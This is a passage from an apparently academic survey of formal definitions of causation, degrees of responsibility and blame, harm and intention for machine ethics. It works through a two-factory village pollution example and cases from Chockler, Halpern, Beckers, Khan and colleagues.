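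An agent's choice can depend on whether the simulation lets the other agent respond. In the version where the speaker factory goes first, its agent will launch if it treats the later medicine launch as fixed, because launching gives −4 and staying idle gives −7. But suppose the medicine factory's agent also compares totals. If the lake were clean and the speaker factory idle, it would stay idle, because launching would give −7 and staying idle would give 0. A speaker agent that foresees this will stay idle too, and the village keeps its water. The scenario in an action language is a fixed timetable of actions, so a program that changes only its own action will miss this better plan.

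For an agent that must choose now and can predict what everyone else will do, comparing totals gives the better answer to the utilitarian's question. An ethical supervisor that also applies the doctrine of double effect or a ban on killing still needs a theory of actual causation. If the same supervisor controlled both factories, it could compare all four totals and keep both idle until somebody repaired the treatment plant. Once the plant was working, the medicine factory could launch alone for a total of +8.

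## From causes to responsibility, blame and harm

A causal verdict doesn't settle who was at fault. If a hotel guest presses a light switch and a short circuit follows, the guest caused it. If a train hits a car that crossed the line illegally, the train driver's actions caused a death. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (Beckers, 2023) gives these as cases of causing something without being responsible for it, because neither person could have known what the action would lead to. An agent can also be at fault without causing the harm. When the speaker factory launches first, the medicine factory's launch doesn't cause the village to lose its water, but its agent may still have acted recklessly by starting up with a broken treatment plant.

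To judge whether an agent is at fault for an outcome it caused, a program needs information about what the agent believed and what else the agent could have done. For an automated agent, a belief can be just a probability that the agent's own program uses.

### Counting the changes needed

*Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) turns the yes-or-no verdict of the original HP definition into a number. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is 0 if the act didn't cause it, and otherwise 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things one must change to make the outcome depend on the act.

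Their main example is an election with eleven voters. If the winner gets six votes to five, each of the six supporters could have changed the result alone, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the vote is 11–0, five others must switch before any one vote matters, so k is 5 and each supporter's degree is 1/6.

In the simultaneous launch, the harm depends on either factory's launch only if we first suppose that the other factory is idle. This supposition changes one fact, so each launch scores 1/2. If the harm had needed both discharges, each launch would score 1. The measure distinguishes harms that either discharge would have caused alone from harms that needed both, while the NESS program's list of causes does not.

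When the speaker factory launches first, its launch scores 1 and the medicine factory's launch scores 0. The speaker factory's launch gets the full score because the outcome depends on it once we hold fixed that the medicine factory's wastewater did not bring the lake to the threshold. Holding this fixed doesn't count as a change because it is what actually happened.

This relies on the odd history in which untreated wastewater enters a clean lake and does no damage. In the parallel case of two rock-throwers, Chockler and Halpern let the modeller exclude such a history as unreasonable. The first thrower's score then falls to 1/2, because one has to imagine that the second never threw. They give 1/2 in their introduction and 1 in their worked example, so even a sole cause's score depends on which histories the modeller allows.

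Degrees of responsibility do not add up to a fixed total. In the 6–5 election, the six supporters' degrees add up to 6. Wright's seven polluters, of whom any five would have been enough, each have a degree of 1/3, because two others must stop before one polluter's discharge matters. If six more polluters join them, each polluter's degree falls to 1/9. A polluter can thus reduce its degree of responsibility by getting others to pollute too, even though it discharges as much as before and the river is dirtier. This makes the degree a poor guide to how much compensation each polluter should pay.

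Chockler and Halpern's measure of responsibility seems to capture part of how people ordinarily judge it. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado had groups of people play a game that involved counting triangles, then compared models of how participants assigned responsibility. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted the answers better than either a simple counterfactual model or a model based on how far off each player's count was.

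### Averaging over what the agent believed

Responsibility in this sense depends on the facts, whether or not the agent knew them. Chockler and Halpern define an agent's degree of blame as its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before acting, weighted by their probability.

Suppose the medicine factory's agent was sure that the speaker factory would launch at the same moment, but thought there was a 0.1 chance that its own treatment plant was broken. The agent's responsibility would be 1/2 if the plant was broken and 0 if it was working, so its degree of blame is 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.05.

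If the speaker factory's agent had the same beliefs about the treatment plant and was equally sure of a medicine launch, its blame would be much higher. If the plant worked, only the speaker discharge would cut off the water, so its responsibility would be 1. Averaging over the agent's beliefs about the plant gives a blame of 0.1 × 1/2 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.95. The two launches had the same causal role, but only the agent behind the medicine launch had good reason to think its own launch was harmless.

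An agent can have some degree of blame for an outcome without any responsibility for it. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows who. That marksman has degree of responsibility 1, and the others have 0. But if each considers all ten equally likely to have the live bullet, each has degree of blame 1/10.

A low score for an ignorant agent is fair only if the ignorance was excusable. A doctor who has never heard of a drug's side effects gets no blame for a death if blame is calculated from what the doctor believed, but a high degree of blame if it is calculated from what the doctor would have believed after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. Similarly, the factory's treatment plant had been out of order since the beginning of the month, and if the agent should have known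 this, the agent's blame rises from 0.05 to 0.5. Someone has to choose which beliefs to use, and Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used what the agent believed, what it should have believed, and what it believed after the event.

They also caution that neither measure settles moral questions, since both leave out the agent's intentions and alternatives. By their definitions, President Truman was partly responsible and to blame for the deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but whether dropping the bombs was morally reprehensible depends on what else he could have done.

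### Whether another choice would have made the harm less likely

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner bring in the alternatives. In *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, they compare the action a that the agent chose with an alternative a′:

blameworthiness relative to a′ = (P(harm if a) − P(harm if a′)) × (N − extra cost of a′) / N

The probabilities are the ones the agent had, or ought to have had. The first bracket counts as 0 if a′ would have made the harm more likely, and the extra cost is 0 if a′ would have cost no more than a. N is larger than the cost of any action, and the larger it is, the less cost matters. The agent's overall degree of blameworthiness is the highest value that any alternative gives.

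The cost term covers cases like that of Bob, who could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life. Bob's choice determined whether Tom died, but we don't normally blame people for not sacrificing their own lives.

Suppose the agent running the medicine factory in the village knows that the treatment plant is broken and thinks the speaker factory has a 0.5 probability of launching. The probability of losing the water is 1 if the agent launches and 0.5 if it stays idle, a difference of 0.5. If we count the lost medicine as the cost of staying idle, put that cost at 8 and set N at 16, the agent's blameworthiness is 0.5 × (16 − 8)/16 = 0.25. With N at 80, it is 0.45. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that the weight given to cost is somewhat subjective.

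The formula doesn't include the actual outcome. Suppose the speaker factory has already launched, but the medicine factory's agent has no way of knowing this and reasonably puts the chance at only 10%. The agent's blameworthiness is 0.9 before costs, even though its launch caused no loss of water. A causal test would miss this recklessness. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner treat blameworthiness as one ingredient of moral responsibility, alongside causation and intention, but they don't give a formula for combining the three.

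If the medicine factory's agent is certain that the speaker factory will launch, the village loses its water with probability 1 whatever the agent does. Its action makes no difference to that probability, so its blameworthiness is 0. If the speaker factory's agent is equally certain that the medicine factory will launch, its blameworthiness is also 0, and both agents are excused on the grounds that the water would have been lost anyway.

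Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner defend a blame score of zero for a single agent. Suppose Jones votes for Smith in an election, and the army will declare Smith the winner however people vote. It seems reasonable that Jones isn't blameworthy for the result. They add that nobody could be certain that the army would succeed, and any doubt gives Jones a positive score, though a small doubt gives only a small one. They were uneasy about a group of fishermen who each justifiably expect the others to overfish. Each fisherman can end up with much less blame than an equal share of the outcome would give him.

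### Blaming a group for what no member could prevent

In *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, Friedenberg and Halpern (2019) consider a hundred fishermen who live by a lake where the fish will die out if at least ten fishermen overfish. Each fisherman thinks it very likely that at least ten others will overfish. They all overfish, and the fish die out. Each fisherman's blameworthiness score is close to 0, even though the group is clearly to blame.

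Their remedy is to score the group first. They compare the chance of the harm as things stood with its chance if the group had coordinated, then allow for the cost of coordinating. The fishermen might have lobbied for a legal limit or installed sensors to monitor each other's catch. The score depends on whether they could have done this and at what cost, not on whether they would have wanted to. If no two of them speak the same language, coordination is so difficult that the group's score is close to 0 too.

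They then divide the group's blame by the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing out what a group produces. Imagine the members joining the group one at a time, in every possible order. Each member's share is the average amount by which its arrival raises the group's blameworthiness. Friedenberg and Halpern choose this method because, by a theorem of Young's, no other satisfies three requirements that they think reasonable:

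- The shares add up to the blame of the whole group.
- Renaming the members changes nothing.
- A member who adds at least as much to every possible group in one situation as in another gets at least as large a share in the first.

Suppose each factory's agent is certain that the other will launch, and suppose agreeing to wait for the repair would have cost nothing. Neither can save the water alone, so each scores 0 as a group of one. Together they could have kept both factories idle, so the pair scores 1. Whichever agent joins second raises the score from 0 to 1, so each gets 1/2. If coordinating had an extra cost of half of N, the pair would score 1/2 and each agent would get 1/4.

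The shares would also be 1/2 each if the harm had needed both discharges. Either agent could then have saved the water alone, so the first to join the group would raise its score to 1 and the second would add nothing. Judged individually, each agent would have a blameworthiness of 1 when both discharges are needed and 0 when either is enough. The shares don't reflect this difference because they must add up to the group's blame, which can't exceed 1.

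Beliefs affect the shares of blame in ways that are harder to predict. Friedenberg and Halpern describe a committee of seven that needs four votes to pass a bill, which fails because five members vote no. One of the five thought that each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, that social pressure could raise those chances, and that changing her own vote would be a large sacrifice. Given her beliefs, the group's blame is about 0.390 and her own is 0.073. If she had thought social pressure less effective, the group's blame would fall to 0.317, but hers would rise to 0.079 because her own vote would matter more. If she had voted yes, her blame would still be 0.022, since she could have put pressure on the others.

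Not everyone accepts that a group's blame can be divided. Friedenberg and Halpern cite the philosopher David Cooper, who compared collective responsibility to the flavour of a stew, which comes from how the ingredients combine and not from a set amount in each. Cooper would presumably reject the requirement that the shares add up. A group also has no single set of probabilities, so it is unclear whose beliefs to use. Friedenberg and Halpern leave that choice to whoever applies the measure.

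### Responsible even when certain

Beckers reaches a verdict against the individual agents without first blaming a group. His definition has three conditions. The first is control, which he takes a working AI system to have over any action that results from the correct operation of its program. The second is causal: the action must have caused the outcome under his counterfactual version of the NESS test. The third is epistemic, and an agent meets it if it believed that some alternative action would have done either of the following:

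1. made the outcome less likely;
2. left the outcome equally likely, but made the agent less likely to be a cause of it.

The second clause covers the two agents that are each certain the other will launch. Staying idle wouldn't have made the loss of water less likely, but it would have kept an agent from being one of the causes. Both are therefore responsible if they launch simultaneously. Beckers argues for this with the examples of a firing squad and of two assassins who each believe the victim is doomed. If certainty about what the others will do were an excuse, nobody would be responsible for the death, which he finds unacceptable.

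The order of the two clauses matters. An earlier definition by the philosophers Braham and van Hees required only that the agent failed to minimise its chance of *causing* the outcome. Beckers gives an example in which this wrongly excuses someone. A bomb has two switches and three detonators. One detonator works if only the first switch is on, another if only the second is on, and a third whenever the first is on. An assassin at the second switch thinks there is a 60% chance that his colleague will turn on the first. He turns on the second, which raises the chance of an explosion from 60% to 100%.

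Yet he has also made himself less likely to cause the explosion. With the second switch on, he causes it only if his colleague leaves the first switch off, which has probability 0.4. Had he left the second switch off, the first detonator would have worked whenever his colleague turned on the first switch, partly because the second was off, so his inaction would have been a cause with probability 0.6. An agent that cared most about not being a cause would turn on the second switch. Beckers therefore considers the chance of causation only when the actions are equally likely to lead to the outcome.

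Beckers also defines a degree of responsibility. It is the amount by which the agent raised the probability of the outcome, plus α times the amount by which the agent raised its own probability of being a cause. Both increases are measured against the best available alternative. If the agent is certain of the other launch, the first increase is 0 and the second is 1, so its degree of responsibility is α. Beckers shows that such an agent is responsible, but he leaves the value of α, and therefore the degree of responsibility, for others to choose.

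The choice of causal test has moral consequences because it can determine whether someone who follows orders counts as a cause. Beckers repeats an example by Rosenberg and Glymour in which a gang leader orders his gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot at once. Any one shot would have been enough. Under Halpern's modified definition, the leader is the only cause, because the death depends on his decision alone. If he hadn't acted, nobody would have. The other gang members are not even parts of a cause. The same would be true in the village if the medicine factory's software were set to launch whenever the speaker factory does. Under Beckers's causal test, the followers in both cases are causes as well.

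The table assumes that both agents know the treatment plant is broken, that each is certain the other will launch, and that they could have coordinated without sacrificing anything. Each cell lists the speaker factory first.

| Measure | Simultaneous launch | Speaker factory first |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility (Chockler and Halpern) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 0 |
| Individual blameworthiness (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner) | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
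| Share of group blameworthiness (Friedenberg and Halpern) | 1/2, 1/2 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| Responsible at all (Beckers) | yes, yes | yes, no |

The two measures of blameworthiness are the same in both columns because they depend on the agents' beliefs and options, which don't change with the order of the launches. The other two measures include a causal test, so the medicine factory is excused when it launches late. Beckers accepts that an assassin whose bullet arrives too late isn't responsible for the death, but holds that the shooting is still blameworthy.

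The disagreement over certainty is partly verbal. Beckers treats responsibility as a weaker notion than blame and a precondition for it. His definition has no term for cost, so an agent that launches to keep patients alive is exactly as responsible for the lost water as one that launches to sell speakers. Deciding whether the first agent deserves blame would also involve costs and how good or bad the outcome was. But the two sides also disagree in substance. For Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, an agent that can't affect the probability of a harm can't be faulted for it, whereas for Beckers it can still be wrong to be one of those who bring it about. Beckers's view is attractive in the case of the firing squad, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's is attractive in the case of the vote that the army will ignore.

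### Two definitions of harm

The cases so far involve a loss that everyone recognises as harm, but a program also needs a way to determine whether somebody has been harmed. The philosopher Ben Bradley reviewed attempts to define harm, called the notion "a Frankensteinian jumble" and proposed replacing it. Lawmakers still use it. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) counts more than 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for the European Union's AI Act.

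The most widely accepted philosophical account of harm compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been without the act. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, make this precise by choosing a default action, such as giving no treatment. They use what the agent did and what followed to work out what would probably have happened under the default action. The harm is how much better off the person would have been, averaged over the possibilities, counting those in which the person would have been no better off as zero.

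Beckers, Chockler and Halpern use actual causation instead, and a default level of well-being instead of a default action. An act harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- The person ends up below the default level.
- The act, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

For causation, they use a version of Halpern's modified definition.

Both groups apply their definitions to the same medical example. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if nobody treats them. Treatment 1 cures 60% and does nothing for the other 40%, of whom half die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Eighty patients in a hundred survive either way, yet both groups report that doctors favour Treatment 1. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, a companion paper that they have since expanded, give the figures for their own definition:

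| Per 100 patients | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed by the disease | 20 | 0 |
| Killed by the treatment | 0 | 20 |
| Harmed, according to Richens and colleagues | 0 | 10 |
| Harmed, according to Beckers and colleagues | 16 | 20 |

Richens and colleagues count a patient as harmed if the patient dies after treatment but would have lived without it. Treatment 1 harms nobody, because it either cures a patient or leaves the disease to run its course. Treatment 2 kills 20 patients, half of whom would have recovered without it, so it harms 10.

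The other row follows if a patient's response to one treatment is independent of the response to the other. Beckers and colleagues compare all three options at once. Treatment 2 would have cured 80% of the 20 patients who die after Treatment 1, so 16 die because they got Treatment 1 rather than Treatment 2. All 20 patients whom Treatment 2 kills count as harmed, including the 10 whom the disease would have killed anyway. The treatment killed those 10 before the disease could, just as the speaker factory cut off the water before the medicine factory could.

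Under Richens and colleagues' basic definition, a doctor who kills a dying patient can argue that the patient would have died anyway, which is the same defence the factories had. Their more general version follows the separate causal paths from act to outcome, and it gives the expected verdict in cases of preemption. But Beckers and colleagues object that Richens and colleagues don't explain how to choose the paths, so a modeller can pick the ones that give the desired answer.

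Counting 16 patients as harmed by Treatment 1 is strange for a different reason. Their doctor chose the treatment that never kills anyone, and nobody could have known that another drug would have worked better for them. The definition still counts them as harmed because they ended up worse off than they could have been, even though no one was at fault. If survival is the default level, leaving everyone untreated would also harm patients. Under Richens and colleagues' definition, it can't harm anyone because it is the default action. Their figures seem closer to what a doctor means by "first, do no harm".

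Their reliance on a default action also creates a problem. Suppose a doctor follows the clinical guidelines, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the outcome of what the doctor did is no worse than the default outcome, so the doctor did no harm by this comparison. Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident.

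Choosing a default level of well-being is no easier. If Batman thinks about giving Robin a set of golf clubs and then keeps them, Robin is worse off than he might have been, but few would say Batman harmed him. Beckers and colleagues set the default at having no new clubs, so the first condition fails. If Robin were Batman's caddy and had received clubs every season, the default would be getting them, and Batman would have harmed him. Similarly, a medicine factory that stays idle either harms its patients or only fails to help them, depending on whether they are entitled to expect the medicine. Beckers and colleagues don't say how to settle disagreements about the default, but they regard it as an advantage that people who disagree about harm can trace their disagreement to it.

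Sometimes an act harms a person and also spares them something worse. In another of their examples, a self-driving car detects a stationary car eight seconds ahead. Its driver, Bob, would need ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into the safety fence, injuring Bob. Had it done nothing, the collision would have injured him more severely. We can assign a value of 1 to Bob being uninjured, 0.5 to hitting the fence and 0 to the collision. If the default level is 1 and we hold fixed that the car never hit the stationary one, then steering into the fence lowered Bob's outcome from 1 to 0.5 and so harmed him.

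For *strict* harm, Beckers and colleagues also require that the alternative would not actually have led to a worse outcome than what happened. By that standard the car didn't strictly harm Bob, because the alternative would have led to a worse outcome, worth 0, and the manufacturer can argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes this third option, and if Bob is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition shows that the two sides disagree about which options the car had, but it doesn't settle who is right.

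A program can use these quantities when it chooses an action. Richens and colleagues score an action by its expected value minus λ times its expected harm, where λ represents how strongly the designer wants the program to avoid harm. If survival is worth 1 and λ is 1, Treatment 1 scores 0.8 and Treatment 2 scores 0.7, although their expected values are equal. With Beckers and colleagues' figures, the same formula gives 0.64 and 0.60, a smaller advantage for Treatment 1.

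Adding up harm across many people raises a further difficulty, which Beckers and colleagues discuss in later work. A policy that is certain to harm one particular person has the same expected harm as a policy that gives each of n people a 1/n chance of the same harm, yet most people find the first more troubling. A policy that harms 1,000 people in a population of 100,000 also looks worse if all of them are poor members of one ethnic minority than if they are selected at random. A program that only minimises total expected harm would treat the two policies in each pair as equal.

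### What an agent intends

Neither harm nor blame takes into account what the agent was trying to do. Programs that apply the doctrine of double effect must consider this, so they need a way to determine which consequences count as intended.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner offer a test of whether an agent that maximises expected utility (the probability-weighted value of the results) performed an action in order to affect a certain result. They ask whether some alternative action would be at least as good for the agent if that result were guaranteed to come out as it would under the original action. The agent acted in order to affect the result only if the answer is yes.

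Suppose the medicine factory's agent values the medicine at 8 and the lost water at −15, and that starting the production line costs 1. The speaker factory is certain to launch. If the patients were guaranteed their medicine, staying idle would save the starting cost, so the agent intends to supply the medicine. If the village were guaranteed to lose its water, launching would still be better than staying idle by 7, so the agent doesn't intend the loss. A saboteur who launched only to cut off the water would have no reason to launch if the water was going to fail anyway, so the test would count the loss as intended.

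The simple test for intention fails when an agent has two aims and either is reason enough to act. Louis plants a bomb to kill both his cousin Rufus and a woman called Sibella. If either death were guaranteed, he would still plant the bomb to cause the other, so the test wrongly implies that he intended neither. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore look for the smallest *set* of results that, if guaranteed, would remove his reason to act. Here the set contains both deaths, so he intends both. If he wanted only Rufus dead, the set would contain only that death, and Sibella's would be a side effect.

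An agent can act to affect a result without intending the result that occurs. A surgeon who removes part of a cancer patient's lung acts to affect whether the patient lives. If the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon didn't intend the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner add that the intended result must be the one the agent valued most among those it considered possible.

The verdict also depends on which alternatives the modeller compares. In one of their examples, a man takes a job that earns him $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. He intends both outcomes if the alternative is not working, but only to impress his girlfriend if the alternative is the equally well-paid job his parents wanted for him, because he would earn the money either way.

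In the ordinary trolley case, the test gives the expected answer: the bystander would pull the lever even if the person on the side track survived, so the death isn't intended. In the loop case, where the person's body stops the trolley, the answer depends on the model. If the model has separate variables for the trolley hitting the person and for the person dying, the bystander intends the collision but not the death. If a single variable covers both, the bystander intends the death. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think the single-variable model suits someone who can't imagine the collision without the death. A program that applied double effect would therefore permit or forbid the same act depending on whether the modeller used one variable or two.

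Intention is also separate from blameworthiness. Suppose Jones poisons Smith, but if he hadn't, a man named Black would have made him shoot Smith. If Jones was certain of this, his degree of blameworthiness for the death is 0, even though he intended to kill Smith.

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward et al., 2024) also gives a formal definition of intention based on causal models, and uses it to infer the intentions of language models and reinforcement learning agents from their behaviour. This matters for systems whose utilities nobody has written down.

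## Uncertain outcomes, incomplete knowledge and the cost of computing causes

In the village case so far, untreated wastewater always pollutes the lake, the program has complete information about which machines are broken, and the model is small enough to work through by hand. These assumptions may not hold for a program that supervises real factories. Shakil Khan, a computer scientist at the University of Regina, has worked with several co-authors to drop such assumptions one at a time.

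They use the situation calculus, in which a situation is a history of actions, and build on Batusov and Soutchanski's account of causes. They define an outcome's direct cause as the action that made it true from then on, and its indirect causes as the earlier actions that made the direct cause possible or effective.

### Harm that depends on how the environment responds

Khan, Lespérance and Rostamigiv (2025), in *Reasoning about Actual Causes in Nondeterministic Domains*, split every action into two parts. The agent decides what to do, and the environment then responds in one of several ways. The environment can't stop an action that is possible, but its response affects the result. If a record contains both parts, the existing definition of cause works unchanged. If it contains only what the agents did, many different histories may fit it, and the causes may differ between them. Khan and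 colleagues therefore define two relations:

- An action *possibly causes* an outcome if it is a cause in at least one history that fits the record and ends with the outcome.
- An action *certainly causes* an outcome if it is a cause in every such history.

Both definitions ignore histories in which the outcome doesn't occur, because they assume that somebody has already observed it.

In their example, a robot sends a message and then moves through three locations. Moving to either of the first two may leave it vulnerable to interference. At the end, the robot is vulnerable. The first move certainly caused this, because it either exposed the robot directly or took it to the only place from which it could make the second move. The second move only possibly caused it, because the robot may already have been vulnerable. The message and the third move are not possible causes.

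The village gives a less tidy result. Suppose wastewater sometimes runs into the lake and sometimes soaks into dry ground. The speaker factory launches first, the medicine factory launches later with its treatment plant out of order, and nobody records where the wastewater went. Four histories fit:

| Speaker wastewater | Medicine wastewater | Village water | Cause of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
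| Reaches the lake | Reaches the lake | Lost | Speaker launch |
| Reaches the lake | Soaks away | Lost | Speaker launch |
| Soaks away | Reaches the lake | Lost | Medicine launch |
| Soaks away | Soaks away | Kept | None |

Once the village has lost its water, only the first three histories remain possible. Exactly one launch caused the loss in each history, but which one differs between histories, so each launch possibly caused it and neither certainly did. If agents are held responsible only for what they certainly caused, neither factory is responsible, but if possible causation is enough, both are, including one that did not cause the loss.

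The definitions don't use probabilities. If the speaker factory's wastewater had a 90% chance of reaching the lake and the medicine factory's had an independent 10% chance, the speaker launch would be the cause with a probability of about 99%, but it would still count only as a possible cause. Chockler and Halpern's degree of blame, which averages over what an agent believed, could use this probability.

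"Certainly causes" is also easy to misread when a program is choosing an action. Suppose only the medicine factory launches, and its wastewater reaches the lake one time in a thousand. The launch still "certainly causes" the loss of water in the defined sense, because it is the cause in every history where the loss occurs. A supervisor that forbade every action that "certainly causes" harm would therefore forbid this launch, however small the risk.

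Khan and colleagues don't apply either relation to a moral rule. They mention treating the environment's response as a cause but set this aside because it raises the question of whether one can blame nature. Their definitions also exclude simultaneous actions. Beckers has extended structural equation models to nondeterministic cases, but Khan and colleagues find it unclear how his models would represent conditions that come and go or the order of events.

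### Finding out what caused a harm

An investigator who doesn't know which history took place can sometimes find out. Khan and Lespérance (2021), in *Knowing Why*, represent an agent's knowledge by the set of situations that it can't rule out. The agent knows that an action was a cause if the action was a cause in all those situations. A sensing action, such as an inspection, lets the agent rule out the situations that conflict with what it observes.

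Their example is a robot holding a block. It drops the block, quenches it (cools it rapidly, which makes it brittle), quenches a second block, then picks up the first one and drops it again. The first block is now broken, but the robot doesn't know whether it was fragile at the start. If it was, the first drop broke it and was the only cause. If it wasn't, all four actions involving that block were causes. The robot therefore knows that the first drop was a cause and that quenching the second block wasn't, but it is unsure about the other actions. It also knows that only glass blocks are fragile at the start, so if it senses that the first block isn't glass, it can conclude that all four actions were causes.

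One item on that list is questionable. If the block wasn't fragile at first, the first drop did no damage and counts as a cause only because the robot needed an empty gripper to pick the block up again. But the robot was already holding the block at the start and could have quenched it in its gripper. The pick-up only undid the first drop, so the robot's one piece of positive causal knowledge depends on a broad definition of cause.

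Khan and Lespérance prove that a yes-or-no inspection reveals all the causes if every situation that the agent considers possible and that agrees with the inspection's result has the same causes as the actual one. Suppose the medicine factory launches first, the speaker factory follows, and an investigator doesn't know whether the treatment plant was working. The medicine launch caused the loss of water if the plant was broken, and the speaker launch did if it was working. Inspecting the plant reveals which launch was the cause, as long as the plant's condition hasn't changed. If a crew has since repaired any fault, the investigator will find the plant working either way and learn nothing about the cause.

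Knowledge can also be part of a causal chain. In another example, a thief goes to a bank, waits in the queue, watches a customer enter a PIN, leaves the queue, steals the card, drinks a coffee and withdraws $500. The causes of him having the money are going to the bank, watching the customer enter the PIN, stealing the card and making the withdrawal. Watching the customer changed only what the thief knew, but he couldn't have withdrawn the money without knowing the PIN.

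This account assumes that every action has a fixed result and that agents observe every action, though not always its effects. It covers knowledge but not beliefs that may be wrong. Khan and Lespérance leave responsibility and blame to future work. The same logic could represent an inspection that the medicine factory's agent skipped before launching, which would be relevant to what the agent ought to have known.

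### Several agents moving at once

The accounts so far allow only one action at a time, so they can't represent the simultaneous launch. *On the Semantics of Actual Causality in Situation Calculus Concurrent Game Structures* (Karimian, Khan and Lespérance, 2025) replaces single actions with rounds. In each round, every agent chooses a move without knowing the others' moves in that round, and the combination determines what happens next.

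The program tests which moves in a round mattered by replacing some of them with "wait", a move that has no effect. It searches for the smallest sets of moves that still bring about the outcome and keep it true for the rest of the history. It then traces a separate causal chain for each set by working backward to the earlier moves that made the set possible or effective.

Karimian and colleagues apply this to a version of the Suzy and Billy story in which Suzy's stones are small and she needs two hits to break the bottle, while Billy needs only one. Suzy picks up her stones and throws one. Later they both throw at the same moment, and the bottle breaks. The program finds two chains. One contains Suzy picking up her stones and throwing twice, and the other contains Billy picking up his stone and throwing once. Neither chain contains both final throws, because either was enough to break the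 bottle.

In the village example, if both factories launch at the same time, this definition produces two chains, each containing one factory's launch. If the harm had needed both discharges, there would be one chain containing both launches. The definition therefore keeps the sufficient sets separate, unlike the NESS program of Sarmiento and colleagues. If the speaker factory launches a round earlier, only its launch is a cause.

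The framework assumes that each combination of moves has a fixed result and that all agents can see the current state and every past move. In the 2025 paper, Karimian and colleagues say they are still investigating responsibility. Their later technical report defines responsibility based on causal contribution, but this definition is not yet a rule about which actions are permissible.

### Harm that builds up gradually

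In *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains*, Khan, Mehmood and Zilles (2026) consider quantities that change continuously between actions, as the level of pollution in a lake usually does. The model is "hybrid" because it combines sudden changes, such as a pipe bursting, with gradual ones, such as a rise in temperature. The sudden changes determine which *context* is active, and the context determines how fast the quantity changes.

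Their example is a nuclear plant whose core starts at −50 degrees. The temperature rises by 35 degrees a second with a ruptured pipe, by 55 with a failed cooling system and by 100 with both. The pipe ruptures at second 5, the cooling fails at second 15, somebody measures the radiation at second 20, and a repair to the pipe follows at second 26. The core passes 1,000 degrees at second 22. To find the primary cause, their term for the direct cause, the program takes two steps:

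1. It finds the stretch of the history in which the temperature passed the limit and then stayed above it. This is the stretch between the measurement and the repair.
2. It finds the action that switched on the context active at that time. Both faults were present, and the cooling failure completed the pair, so the cooling failure is the primary cause.

The measurement was more recent, but it had no effect on the temperature. Without the rupture, the core would have been at only 555 degrees at second 26, but the rupture still doesn't count as a cause because the definition allows only one primary cause and leaves indirect causes to future work.

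This restriction has an odd result when pollution builds up gradually in the lake. Suppose each factory raises the pollution indicator by 10 points an hour and the threshold is 100. The speaker factory launches at 8 a.m. and the medicine factory at noon, when the indicator has reached 40. Together they bring it to the threshold at 3 p.m. The medicine launch is the primary cause because it began the period in which both factories were discharging, yet the speaker factory supplied 70 of the 100 points. Under a moral rule based only on primary causes, the larger polluter would not be blamed.

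Khan and colleagues also test their definition with a modified but-for test. The program removes the primary cause and checks whether another action now counts as the primary cause. If so, it removes that action too, and repeats the process. In the village, removing the medicine launch only delays the loss of water until 6 p.m., and the speaker launch becomes the primary cause. Once the program has removed both launches, the village keeps its water. The speaker launch, the backup cause, came before the actual cause, which Khan and colleagues point out can't happen when all changes are sudden.

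They prove that if none of the relevant contexts was active at the start, these removals either eliminate the outcome or make the remaining history impossible. They don't present this as proof that the definition is correct, since a definition under which the last action is always the cause would pass the same test. The definition doesn't cover compound outcomes, such as a core overheating while an alarm is off, and the paper doesn't connect it to a moral rule.

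### How hard it is to decide whether something is a cause

Uncertainty also adds to the computing cost. If twenty actions can each turn out in two ways, more than a million histories fit the same record. To avoid listing them, Khan and colleagues use regression, which turns a question about the end of a history into an equivalent question about its beginning. To ask whether an action b caused an outcome in a history that ends with action a, the program considers three possibilities:

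- b is a itself, and it made the outcome true.
- The outcome was already true before a and remained true, and b had caused it earlier.
- a made the outcome true, and b had earlier made a possible or effective.

Each step shortens the history by one action, until only facts about the start remain. Khan and colleagues prove that the answer stays the same. They say the resulting formulas are more compact than a list of all the histories, but they don't prove a limit on their size.

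The HP definition requires a different kind of search, even when nothing is uncertain. Under the modified version, the program has to find a set of facts to hold fixed. When it tests the speaker launch in the five-variable model of the village, it can choose from three variables, which gives eight sets to try. With forty variables to choose from, there would be more than a trillion sets.

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how fast the work of solving them grows with the size of the input. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems for which a computer can check a proposed proof of "yes" in polynomial time, though finding the proof may take far longer. A problem is *NP-hard* if it is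 at least as hard as every problem in NP, and *NP-complete* if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time method for one NP-complete problem would give such a method for all of them. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

Halpern showed in his 2015 paper that deciding whether a single event is a cause under the modified version is NP-complete. If someone proposes which facts to hold fixed, the program can check the proposal by solving the equations once. For a joint cause, such as the two simultaneous launches, the program must also show that no smaller part of it would qualify. This puts the problem in the class Dᵖ, where each problem requires a "yes" to one NP question and a "no" to another.

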